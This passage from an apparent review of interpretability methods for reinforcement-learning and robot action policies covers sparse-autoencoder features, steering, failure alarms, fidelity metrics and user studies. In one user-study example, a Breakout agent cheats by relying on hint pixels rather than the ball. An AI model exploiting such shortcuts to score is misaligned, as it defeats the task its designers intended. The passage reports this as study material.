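| GR00T N1.5 | Diffusion | The starting noise |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Direct prediction of continuous values | Nowhere |

OpenVLA describes each action with seven tokens, each of which has 256 possible values. It computes a probability for every value, as an Atari agent does for every action. A program can sample a value from these probabilities or always take the most likely one.

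Flow matching works differently. It starts from random numbers and repeatedly nudges them towards a plausible movement:

x ← x + δ · u(x, image, instruction)

where u is the network's output and δ is a small step size. Suppose people in the recordings passed an obstacle on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40% of the time. A well-trained policy would turn about 60% of its starting points into movements to the left. This policy is stochastic, but the number 0.6 doesn't appear anywhere in its output. To estimate it, somebody has to run the policy many times on the same image. Diffusion also turns noise into an action gradually.

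An action probability may also come from imitation. A robot may go left 60% of the time simply because the people it copied did, even if one side is better.

Häon and colleagues were the first to steer such models through their internal parts. They labeled each neuron with the words its output made most likely. In simulation, when they held 10 or 20 of OpenVLA's "fast" neurons at a high value, the arm moved 28% further on average than when they did the same with "slow" neurons. The model had therefore kept a connection between words and movements, although its training rewarded only correct action tokens.

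### Training a sparse autoencoder

A network represents more things than it has activations, so most activations mix several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the mixture. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give a clear account of the method. In slightly simplified notation, an encoder turns the activations h into features,

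f = ReLU(Wh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = c + Σ fᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, and the second penalizes activity in the features. Suppose h = (3, 4), c is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild h with activities of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can do it alone with an activity of 5, so using the single feature gives a lower loss. Many researchers drop the second term and keep only the k most active features at each step.

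A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels, using activations from the policy's own runs or from recorded demonstrations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) represents 2,048 activations of π0.5 as 2,048 features and keeps the 100 largest. In the paper's experiments, increasing the number of features mostly added ones that never became active.

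An SAE's copy of a layer's activations can be accurate and still lose information needed to control the robot. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of one layer with the SAE's copy and let the robot continue. OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its simulated tasks. With a copy that preserved 99.9% of the variance in layer 16, it completed none. Even in the last layer, the replacement reduced its success rate to 35%. π0.5 stayed above 95% in every layer they tried. They suggest that small errors cause OpenVLA to output the wrong tokens and that these mistakes build up. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless, and it stayed stuck because the camera image had stopped changing.

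How researchers prepare the activations also matters. π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time and has a separate list of activations for each. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that averaging the 50 lists before applying the SAE cut π0.5's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE still reconstructed the averages accurately.

To avoid such damage, Jin and colleagues leave the original activations in place and add only the effect of the edit:

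h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ fᵢuᵢ

The sum covers the features to be changed. With α = 0 these features disappear, and with α = 2 they double. Whatever the SAE did not reconstruct remains in h.

### How a feature gets its name

Swann and colleagues named features by looking at recordings. They plotted when each feature was active during an episode and then searched for the episodes in which it was most active. One feature of π0.5 became active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. Another was active while the arm carried the object, and grew stronger as the arm neared the destination. In a random sample of 120 features from two models, they could interpret 95.

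A pattern that a person finds in a few striking examples may not hold elsewhere. Jin and colleagues therefore use the arm's path to identify events, such as a grasp or a release, and rank features by how sharply their activity changes at these events. This method finds the features automatically, but it misses events that don't change the path, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

Ahmed and colleagues use the strictest rule. They fix a list of concepts before they look at any features and calculate

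- precision, the share of a feature's active moments in which the concept is true
- recall, the share of the concept's moments in which the feature is active.

Suppose a feature is active 100 times, and the gripper closes next in 95 of those cases, but the gripper closes 400 times in all. The feature's precision is 95% and its recall is 24%. It is a reliable sign that the gripper will close, but the gripper often closes without it. A feature gets a name only if both numbers are high enough, and keeps it only if they stay high enough in new episodes. This rule can only find concepts that are already on the list.

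### Does the feature move the arm?

Even if a feature's name has perfect precision, the feature could be a side effect rather than a cause of the behavior. In Swann and colleagues' steering tests, the "above the object" feature made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. The "carrying" feature made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, once pushing a basket out of the way. These examples are convincing, but they tried each feature on three tasks, which is too few to measure how reliably steering works. They also report that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect.

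Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 features of OpenVLA that represented a direction of movement. For 12 of them, holding the feature at a high value raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of the same strength didn't steer the arm.

This kind of test doesn't suit every part of a policy. In π0.5, Jin and colleagues found that changing single features in the part that processes images and words had hardly any effect. In the part that produces movements, suppressing the top features in almost any ranking made the robot fail. Neither result helps much in working out what an individual feature means.

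A single direction may also be unsuited to a concept such as the gripper's position, which has three dimensions. An SAE has to cover the possible positions with many separate features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses features with three numbers each. It studies MolmoAct2, another VLA. In tests with two objects on a table, editing features made the arm reach for the object that the instruction had not mentioned.

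| What the edit changed | 3-number features needed | Effect | SAE features needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The location of the target | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The effect is measured relative to the effect of replacing all the activations at that point. The new method needs fewer features, but each one contains three numbers. For the image, the new method changes about 61 numbers, while the SAE changes about 36 and has a larger effect. The new method's main advantage is that the reader has fewer features to name.

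### General features and memorised ones

Swann and colleagues wanted to know whether features stand for something general, such as grasping, or for one particular training episode. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to the labels. For LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the probability that a feature is general is

σ(−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·m − 0.36·r)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), o is how many times the feature switches on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, m is its typical peak, and r is how long it stays on as a fraction of the episode. They applied the formula to every feature:

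| Policy | Training recordings | Features | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal, one part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO, 130 tasks | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 | DROID, 1,545 tasks | 6,649 | 89.2% |

More varied recordings went with more general features, much as more varied levels did in CoinRun. The percentages depend heavily on the formula. With m = 0.5 and r = 0.1, it gives a feature that switches on once in every episode only a 0.43 probability of being general, but 0.83 if the feature switches on twice per episode. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some general features count as memorised because the relevant situation is rare.

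Ahmed and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They point out that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations for all parts of the image and all words before training the SAE, which mixes information the policy keeps separate. When they trained an SAE on each list of activations separately, they found many features whose names remained accurate from new starting positions and on a new task. The averaging probably hid some general features, though the two groups also used different tests of generality.

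Grant and colleagues looked for memorisation without using SAEs. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm repeated the movements of the old task. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. They conclude that the activations encode a path to fixed coordinates rather than an idea such as "pick up the cup".

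That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of the part of π0.5 that produces movements. By then the network has probably finished most of the calculation, so inserting old activations there is close to playing back the old movements. A policy with a good general concept of cups might well repeat the old movements too.

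The robots' behavior without any editing provides better evidence. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which slightly moving the objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%. They also gave π0.5 an empty instruction. It still succeeded 62% of the time in a set of tasks where the task was obvious from the scene, compared with 6% in a set where the instruction mattered more.

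Researchers can also use features to find the recordings that produced a behaviour. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature that was active when a robot recovered from a failed attempt. The researchers used this feature to find the training data most responsible for the skill, and leaving out less than 1.4% of the data removed the skill.

### Warning of a failure

If features show what a policy is about to do, they may also show that something is going wrong. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for signs of failure using an SAE with 2,048 features, trained on 500 robot runs. Ahmed and colleagues built an alarm that also shows why it was triggered.

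Their program records whether each named feature is active, how active it has been over three time spans, and how often it has switched on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a risk score, and the alarm sounds if the score stays high for several frames. Because the score is a sum, the program can calculate exactly how much each feature adds:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, wⱼ is its weight and a bar marks the reference value. If "arm going down next" has a switching rate of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.1, and the weight is 2, it adds 1 to the score.

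If the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The program reports an early decision to close if the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not.

On π0.5, the alarm ranked a failing case above a successful one 99.1% of the time. An alarm that used all the activations without naming any features did so 98.8% of the time and raised twice as many false alarms, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy. The sum explains why the alarm sounded, but the robot may have failed for another reason. To show that closing early caused the failure, one would have to suppress that feature and see whether the robot then picks up the bowl. If the policy starts from random noise, one would also have to rerun the scene with different noise, because the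 noise alone may have caused the failure.

### The average action or the whole distribution?

Most of these experiments measure where an action distribution is centred or what the agent does. In the maze, the main test of the cheese channels counted changes in the most probable action. The robot studies mostly report success rates, paths and directions of movement. A feature can make a policy much more or less random without changing any of these measurements much.

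Suppose that suppressing one feature changes the car's usual probabilities to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and suppressing another swaps the first two:

| | Left | Right | Brake | Most probable action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Left | 0.90 |
| Without feature A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Left | 0.39 |
| Without feature B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Right | 0.90 |

Feature A accounts for most of the randomness in the car's actions, and feature B accounts for none of it. A test based only on the most probable action would show no effect from A.

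Two studies come closer to explaining the whole distribution over actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an agent that plays a game with hidden rules. The sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the agent's activations, and a second output is trained to predict the scores of all possible actions from the same features. This encourages the features to retain the information that the action probabilities depend on. But the paper then compares the features with concepts such as the shape the agent selected, so the explanation is again about a single choice.

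*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* measures how much the log probability of recorded actions changes when a copy replaces the original activations. For actions drawn from the policy itself, the average drop in log probability would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the altered distribution. One version of the method also trains the features to avoid the errors that would change these probabilities most. This approach can show that a set of features preserves the distribution, but not which feature makes it wide or narrow. The study's steering tests used six noise seeds per scene, mainly to check that the arm still reached for the new object.

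The strong edits in steering tests are poorly suited to finding the source of a policy's randomness. When Ahmed and colleagues hold a feature so high that at least 92% of steps go one way, little variation is left to study. A gentler experiment would suppress one feature at a time and measure the entropy of OpenVLA's action tokens. For π0.5, researchers could run the same image through a hundred noise samples, with and without the feature, and compare the spread of the movements.

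## How can we tell whether an explanation is faithful and useful?

When researchers removed the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent's network, the agent ran into buzzsaws, which was good evidence that the feature was labeled correctly. Many explanations are harder to test directly. Researchers instead check how often a readable copy of the policy agrees with the original, measure how much there is to read, or test whether people can use the explanation to predict an agent's behavior, compare agents or repair them. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

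### Why agreement misleads when the policy is random

*ReShap* defines fidelity as the share of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action. This is a reasonable start for deterministic policies, but when policies are stochastic, a perfect copy can score lower than a bad one.

Suppose the car steers left with probability 0.5, steers right with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2. If the copy has probabilities q and draws its actions independently, the chance that the two agree is

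Σ p(a) q(a)

A perfect copy agrees with the original 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time, while a copy that always steers left agrees 50% of the time. No copy can do better, because the agreement rate is a weighted average of the car's own probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. Choosing the copy with the highest agreement therefore tends to favor one that has lost the original's randomness. For the penalty taker who shoots left 40% of the time, an exact copy agrees on 52% of kicks and a copy that always shoots right agrees on 60%, although a goalkeeper would soon learn to stop the copy that always shoots right.

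Comparing only the most probable actions gives the perfect copy a score of 100%, but it gives the same score to any other copy that favours steering left. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in distillation, and the total variation distance compare the probabilities themselves. The total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, is the share of decisions on which the two policies would differ if their random choices were coordinated to agree as often as possible.

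| Copy (left, right, brake) | Agreement of independent draws | Same most probable action | Total variation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 38% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too even (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 35.5% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Far too confident (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 47.5% | Yes | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Always left (1, 0, 0) | 50% | Yes | 0.50 | Infinite |

Both distances rank the perfect copy first, but computing them requires the original policy's probabilities. A robot policy that turns random noise into movements doesn't output probabilities, so researchers would have to estimate the distance from many samples. Both distances also treat an error on an empty road the same as an equally large error in front of an obstacle. Any average also depends on the states it covers. *ReShap* records states that the original policy visits, but a copy that makes mistakes will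 soon reach states outside that set.

### Return, and reasons that match

The difference in return between the copy and the original reflects how much the copy's mistakes matter. For one lunar landing agent in *ReShap*, a decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of that return. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one.

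Judging a copy by its return makes sense for choosing a policy to use, but not for choosing an explanation. A copy with twice the original's return evidently behaves differently. Even equal returns don't show that two policies behave alike, since a car that always passes obstacles on the left may get exactly the same return as one that always passes on the right. For an explanation, it seems best to report both the difference in return and a distance between the policies' action probabilities, measured on states that both policies visit.

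A copy can also match the original's behaviour for different reasons. In normal play, a readable copy that followed the ball would almost always have chosen the same actions as the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle. Only an altered game would have revealed the difference. Atrey and colleagues similarly used edited games to expose mistaken explanations based on saliency maps.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws a graph of which quantities influence which others during play. The paper describes the graph as faithful to the policy's behaviour over recorded games, not to the network's internal reasoning. To test it, they compared how accurately the graph and a decision tree predicted the agent's actions. The tree was more accurate in a pole-balancing task (94.1% against 91.4%), and the graph was more accurate in a small strategy game (86.0% against 80.3%). The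 test included only cases in which the graph showed some cause for the action, so the figures don't cover decisions the graph left unexplained.

### Measuring reading effort without readers

Researchers who build decision trees often report the number of nodes. This works for comparing two trees but not for comparing a tree with a formula, and it counts the whole tree even though nobody reads all of it to work out one action. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked how to measure the interpretability of policies without user studies. In the large distillation study published a year later, Kohler and colleagues proposed measuring how long a policy takes to run and how large its code is.

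The policies first have to be in the same form. A program can run any policy with a single line such as `policy.predict(s)`, which hides the arithmetic. The researchers "unfold" this line into every step a person would have to carry out. For a car that has to get up a hill, a linear policy becomes three weighted sums of position and speed, followed by two comparisons to find the largest. Before unfolding, policies of the same type took about the same time to run however many parameters they had. Afterwards, bigger policies took longer, as expected.

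The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees ran faster than neural networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. So a small network may be easier to read in full, while a tree is easier to use for a single decision. The researchers also summed the run time over whole episodes, because an operator might have to read the policy at every step, and found the same trade-offs with performance.

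Another possible measure is how long a computer takes to prove something about the policy. Bastani and colleagues compared trees with networks this way. Kohler and colleagues object that different programs verify the two, so the difference in time partly reflects the programs. When they used one program on networks alone, with 500 random questions per task, larger networks took longer to verify.

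They support their measures by noting that the results fit earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. This is reassuring but indirect, because nobody read the policies themselves. The measures also can't detect whether a policy's inputs mean anything. In the unfolded programs, inputs have labels such as `s[0]`, whether they stand for a speed or for an anonymous feature. Replacing "TrackPos" with "x15" throughout the racing program would make it slightly smaller without changing how fast it runs, so it would score as slightly easier to read.

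An effort measure should also apply to the policy whose score is reported. *ReShap* cuts off its printed trees at three levels to make them legible, but reports scores for the full trees.

### What people can do with an explanation

Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and found that most evaluated their methods without human participants. The lack of user studies is most striking for policies meant to be readable by design, where only two of the 18 works listed in the review's table included one.

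In one of the two, Silva and colleagues asked people to rate statements about decision trees and a small neural network, such as "The model's logic is easy to follow". Such ratings are easy to collect, but people can be wrong about what they understand. *XRL-Bench* (2024), which presents a set of automatic tests, warns that relying too much on human judgement may reward explanations for being persuasive. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, share this worry but want to keep human participants and give them tasks with right answers, such as predicting the agent's next action, naming its goal, or finding a change to the situation that would alter its choice.

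In an early study of agents with visual input, Greydanus and colleagues showed people videos of two Breakout agents, one of which cheated by using hint pixels. Without saliency maps, 67.7% thought the cheating agent mainly used the ball. With the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels, and 58.1% picked the honest agent as the one with the more robust strategy. This is a success for saliency maps, but the case was easy because the hint pixels were a bright patch in a fixed place. The same people also saw the videos twice, always with the maps second, so some may have improved just by watching again.

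The task used to test an explanation also has to depend on the agent. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could tell whether object saliency maps belonged to a Pac-Man clip they had just watched. But a map that coloured in every object on the screen, regardless of how the network used it, would probably pass this test too. The study's other task, predicting Pac-Man's next move, provides better evidence about the agent.

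### One hundred people and four explanations

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They trained four deep Q-network agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw a moment from a game with an explanation and had to pick the agent's goal. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

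| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the video let people identify every goal more often than guessing would. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to die, because only its rewards were negative and people just had to notice the minus sign. The saliency maps came from *Explain Your Move*, which tries to isolate what matters for the chosen action, but the most popular answer among people who saw them was wrong for all four goals.

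This is arguably unfair to saliency maps as a method, since they are meant to explain a single action. It is fairer to how people use them, because researchers have often read goals and intentions into such maps.

The ratings were a poor guide to what people had learned. Participants gave the description of the next action and the video almost the same rating for understanding, but they identified the goal about half as often with the description. When they were very confident about an answer based on the description, they did slightly worse than chance. According to Towers and colleagues, two earlier studies also found high confidence combined with poor performance. One was *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), where people saw Pac-Man images altered in ways that would change the agent's action and had to work out the agent's priorities. Yet in the 2021 study, similar images helped non-experts spot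 a flawed agent, perhaps because it's easier to notice a flaw in an agent than to identify its goal.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a much smaller study. Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS, a simple war game. With the causal graph, they got 8 of 8 answers right. Without it, they got 4 of 8, although they could review earlier moments and see each feature's Shapley value. If the graph made no difference and the answers were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. The researchers call the evidence exploratory. The agent also received a grid of symbols instead of pixels, and experts chose the quantities in the graph, such as the number of enemy barracks.

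### Finding a planted fault

Repairing an agent takes more than predicting its actions, so researchers can also test whether explanations help people find the cause of a fault. If they plant the fault themselves, they know the right answer. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a driving agent behaves normally until some event makes it switch to another policy, such as one that tries to hit other cars. Participants try to find the event, either by searching for moments that interest them or by watching clips selected by the HIGHLIGHTS method. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and asked them which feature of the surroundings had made an agent fail.

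Other tests measure teamwork. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played the cooking game Overcooked with an agent that explained itself in text, in speech or not at all. The researchers recorded scores and workload as well as opinions. Better scores with explanations would show that the explanations helped people play, but a simple "I'll get the onions" can help without teaching people much about the policy.

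These tasks would need different scoring for a stochastic policy. If the car steers left with probability 0.5, someone who understands it perfectly can predict its next action only half the time, and so can someone who thinks it always steers left. It would be better to ask people for the probability of each action and score them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the action the car then took. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a person who gives those numbers scores −1.03 on average, while one who answers 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores −1.55. The true probabilities give the highest possible average, so the score rewards people for knowing how random the agent is.

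### Does a readable policy have to perform worse?

Restricting the kind of policy can't raise the best possible score. The best tree with 16 leaves is at most as good as the best policy of any kind, so the dispute is about how large the loss is and whether it can be zero.

Many experiments have found that simpler policies earn less reward, including those with small trees for lunar landing and the running robot. But Kohler and colleagues found that policies for lunar landing could become simpler, up to a point, without losing reward, and that only the simpler policies solved Pong. The researchers suggest that simplicity can prevent a policy from fitting its training data too closely. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* also reports readable programs that match the networks they imitate and that people could edit.

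All these experiments compare policies that somebody managed to find. If a tree scores worse than a network, a better tree of the same size may exist that the algorithm missed. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, make this point about chess, Go and Atari, and then settle the question for one kind of task. They prove that for any maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, some decision tree gives an optimal policy and has a depth of at most the order of

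log k + 2^d

In two dimensions, the proof works like this:

1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each of which is either completely free or completely blocked.
2. Some shortest path to the goal first goes to a corner of the agent's rectangle and then moves from corner to corner. There are only finitely many corners, so a standard algorithm can find the shortest way from each one.
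3. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, halving the number of possible columns with each question and then doing the same for the rows.
4. It then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the four corners and heads for the best one.

With ten obstacles, there are at most 21 lines in each direction, so there are at most 22 columns and 22 rows. Finding the column takes five questions, finding the row takes five more, and picking the corner takes three comparisons. These thirteen questions are enough to decide where to go, and the resulting path is as short as any a neural network could find.

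Kohler and colleagues ask how we know such a tree is interpretable. The objection has some merit, because the proof limits the tree's depth but not its total size. In the example, the tree has to cover up to 484 rectangles with up to four choices in each. A person could easily follow one decision but would struggle to understand the whole policy.

The assumptions also avoid the difficulties that images and randomness create. The agent knows its exact coordinates and can see everything relevant, so it never needs to act at random. Its moves always work as intended. Mansour and colleagues extend the result to moves that fail with a fixed probability and leave the agent in place, but these failures don't change which policy is best. The number of dimensions matters too, since 2^d is 4 in a two-dimensional maze but 1,024 in ten dimensions.

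The proof refutes the claim that readability always reduces performance, but it doesn't show how much performance an agent with a camera would lose. In the three-cell corridor, the loss depended on which features the tree could use and whether it could act at random. A comparison that allows only deterministic trees over badly chosen features will overstate the performance loss that readability requires.

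### Is a readable tree over unreadable perception interpretable?

A system can keep performance high by processing the image with a neural network and making only the last stage readable. *ReShap* does this for Ms. Pac-Man with a decision tree, and a language model turns the tree's decisions into text. One explanation is that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The text is accurate and easy to follow, but it contains nothing about ghosts or pellets.

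An explanation can do perfectly on every automatic measure without showing how the decision is made. Suppose a network drives a car from camera images, and its last layer outputs a single number, x₁, that is positive when the car should steer left. The rule "if x₁ is positive, steer left, otherwise steer right" has only two leaves, agrees with the network every time, earns the same return and takes almost no time to run. But the network has already computed the decision by the time the rule is applied. *ReShap*'s 16 features come from an image encoder of the kind used in policy networks, so part of the decision may already be in them.

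The main argument for such designs is that they separate perception from the decision rule, so if a car hits an obstacle, engineers can check which of the two was wrong. Pilots trust an altimeter without being able to follow its workings because somebody has tested it against known heights. People could trust a tree over "distance to the obstacle" in the same way, even if nobody can read the network that estimates the distance. But this requires a correct value to test the estimate against, and a feature such as x₁₅ has none.

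Trees over unnamed features can still be useful. *ReShap*'s tree for the Ms. Pac-Man agent that never changed its action has a single leaf, which shows that the agent ignored what was happening in the game. A reader can see this without knowing what any feature means. A tree can also show that some action never occurs, or that the decision stage doesn't use a certain feature.

It seems most accurate to call the decision stage interpretable when its inputs have names that someone has checked against the world, and to make no such claim about the whole agent. If the inputs have no names, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable.

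User studies can hide this difference. *ReShap* tested its approach by giving 50 people Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree and asking which action the tree would choose. The four questions supplied feature values, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12. Somebody who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could answer them by comparing numbers, so correct answers would show only that people can follow a tree. A more demanding test would show people the game screen without the feature values and ask what the agent will do. People might be able to answer this for the lunar lander, because they can see how fast the spacecraft is falling.
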